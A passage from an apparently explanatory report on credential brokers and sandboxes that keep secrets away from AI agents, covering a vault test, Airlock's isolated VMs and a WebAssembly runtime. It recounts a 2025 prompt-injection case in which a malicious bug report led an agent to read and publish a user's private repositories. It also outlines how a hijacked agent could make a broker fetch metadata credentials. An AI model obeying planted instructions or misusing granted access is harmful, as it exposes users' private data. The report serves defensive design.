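| Continue from another computer | Until the credentials expire | Until the link expires | No, if the broker accepts only the private network |

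The attacker can save a false report in every case, because saving the report is the agent's job. Only checking the report's contents could reveal that it is false.

### A vault tested from the inside

Public tests of credential brokers are rare. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested one made by their own company, Corvic. Corvic's platform gives an agent's code a list of connectors, each standing for an outside service. When the code sends a request to one of these services, the platform adds the credential as the request leaves.

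On 27 September 2026 the researchers ran code in Corvic's sandbox that searched for credentials and tried to misuse the connectors. They wrote down the expected result of each check beforehand, and all 16 security checks came out as expected:

- A request to GitHub succeeded, although the code that sent it contained no credential.
- The code found no secrets in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed.
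- Three websites that repeat back whatever request they receive showed no sign of the credential.
- OpenAI's service refused a request because it carried no key, so the platform had not sent GitHub's credential there.
- Requests to Amazon's and Google's metadata services got no answer within six seconds.

The GitHub request matters because a sandbox with no network connection at all would have passed most of the other checks.

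Kenney and colleagues write that the timeouts show the metadata services were unreachable during the test, but do not formally prove that the sandbox is isolated from them. The Amazon check also used IMDSv1, so it did not attempt the token exchange that a determined attacker would try.

A separate connector, for a source of economic data, failed because the service expects its key in the web address, but the vault had stored it as a header. The vault did not leak the key, but an owner who moves credentials into a broker still has to set up each service correctly.

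The study is small, and the researchers did not test redirects, browser tools or an approved service that becomes malicious. Its results are good evidence that this kind of separation can work in a real product, but weak evidence that it would stop a serious attack.

### Airlock's separate virtual machine

A broker protects credentials only if the agent cannot take over the broker. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft that puts the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines. The processor's hardware protects each virtual machine's memory from the other and from the host computer.

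The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own. Every connection and file request goes to the supervisor, which checks it against the owner's policy and logs it. The agent receives fake credentials, and the supervisor swaps in the real ones when a request goes to an approved address. The real credentials are not on the agent's machine, so the agent does not have them even if it takes over the machine's operating system or finds another route to the network.

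Abdollahi and colleagues note that a credential could still get back to the agent if an approved service includes the request's headers in its reply to the agent's machine. The design also does not cover misuse of services that the owner has approved.

No commercial processor with the required Arm security features was available, so the researchers had to approximate Airlock's speed on a development board. They ran 12 agent tasks six times each. The average task took 91.4 seconds with Airlock and 85.7 seconds without it, an increase of 7%. The local work took a third longer, but most of the time was spent waiting for the model. Sending log records to a tamper-proof outside ledger raised the average to 95 seconds.

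These tests measured performance. The researchers base their case for Airlock's security on their analysis of the design, not on an attempt by a capable agent to break out.

### A program that receives one function

An owner can also run a program in an environment where it cannot request credentials. Vollmer built such an environment with WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in a strict sandbox. A WebAssembly component cannot open a network connection or read a file unless the runtime, the software that runs it, supplies a function for that purpose.

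Vollmer's demonstration runs on Amazon's Lambda service. The component declares that it needs a function for saving files to a particular bucket. A tool reads that declaration, creates the bucket and gives the runtime's role only the permissions it needs. The runtime then passes the component a function that saves a file to that bucket, given its name and contents. The function does not reveal the credentials or even the bucket's name to the component.

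Vollmer tested each step of what the article calls "access forging", which means getting credentials from a metadata service or environment variables and then using them to call Amazon. Every step failed because the component had no network access and could not read the environment. An ordinary Lambda program, by contrast, could use its role to make calls that its developer never intended.

This protection slows programs down. The median start time was 106 milliseconds, compared with 5 for an ordinary program, though compiling the component in advance reduced it to 12.5. Sorting a million numbers took about one and a half times as long. The runtime holds the credentials, so a flaw in it could expose them.

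Vollmer designed this for ordinary cloud programs, and the demonstration can only save files. The design could suit a single tool that an agent calls, such as one that files reports. An agent that needs a full desktop or installs arbitrary software could not work inside it.

### What a hijacked agent can still do

The main objection to all these designs is that an attacker may not need the credentials. A broker that sends emails, deletes records or reads customer files for an agent will also do so when the agent is following an attacker's instructions.

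*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists five recent incidents, including one in 2025 in which a malicious bug report in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent had a token that covered every repository the user could access. The attacker didn't need to steal the token, so moving it into a broker with the same permissions would not have prevented the attack.

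Kenney and colleagues accept this. They gave each of eight threats a score out of 25, based on their own judgement, before and after adding a vault. The score for an attacker finding credentials on the machine fell from 20 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. They recommend checking each request's destination, method and contents outside the model, and requiring human approval for actions such as deleting or publishing data.

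The broker is also an attractive target because it holds many customers' credentials. In June 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that its users had stored with it, and advised them to replace their credentials. A broker usually runs in the cloud with a role, so it has a metadata service too. If it will fetch any address an agent requests, a hijacked agent can make it request the metadata address and get the broker's credentials, which are much more powerful than any the agent would have had. The Capital One breach exploited the same weakness, and a broker must refuse to fetch such addresses.

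Running a broker also takes work. Cundric counts three services to deploy instead of one and an extra network step for every operation, but finds the delay negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply, and Airlock's figures support that. A small team with one agent may find the extra services harder to justify than Browser Use did with millions of agents.

Brokers also have no common standard, and Ganesan notes that the secrets inside them are still bearer tokens. Ganesan proposes giving each agent signing keys that cannot leave secure hardware, and having a person sign a statement of what the agent may do. This would make key theft much less of a concern, but nobody has built the full system, and a hijacked agent could still misuse whatever the statement allows.

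A broker is still much better than an attached role because it can enforce limits that fit the job, which are hard to express in a role's permissions. Suppose the agent from the earlier example also has to consult old reports, and the broker allows 20 reads per job. A hijacked agent could steal 20 of the 1,041 reports, or about 2%, whereas an attacker with the role's credentials could take them all.

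The attacker also has to keep going through the broker. Every call carries a job token, so the owner can see which job made it, whereas calls signed with a shared role all look alike. When the owner ends the job, the broker refuses its next request, and other agents keep their access. Only upload and download links that the broker has already issued still work, and those expire in minutes.
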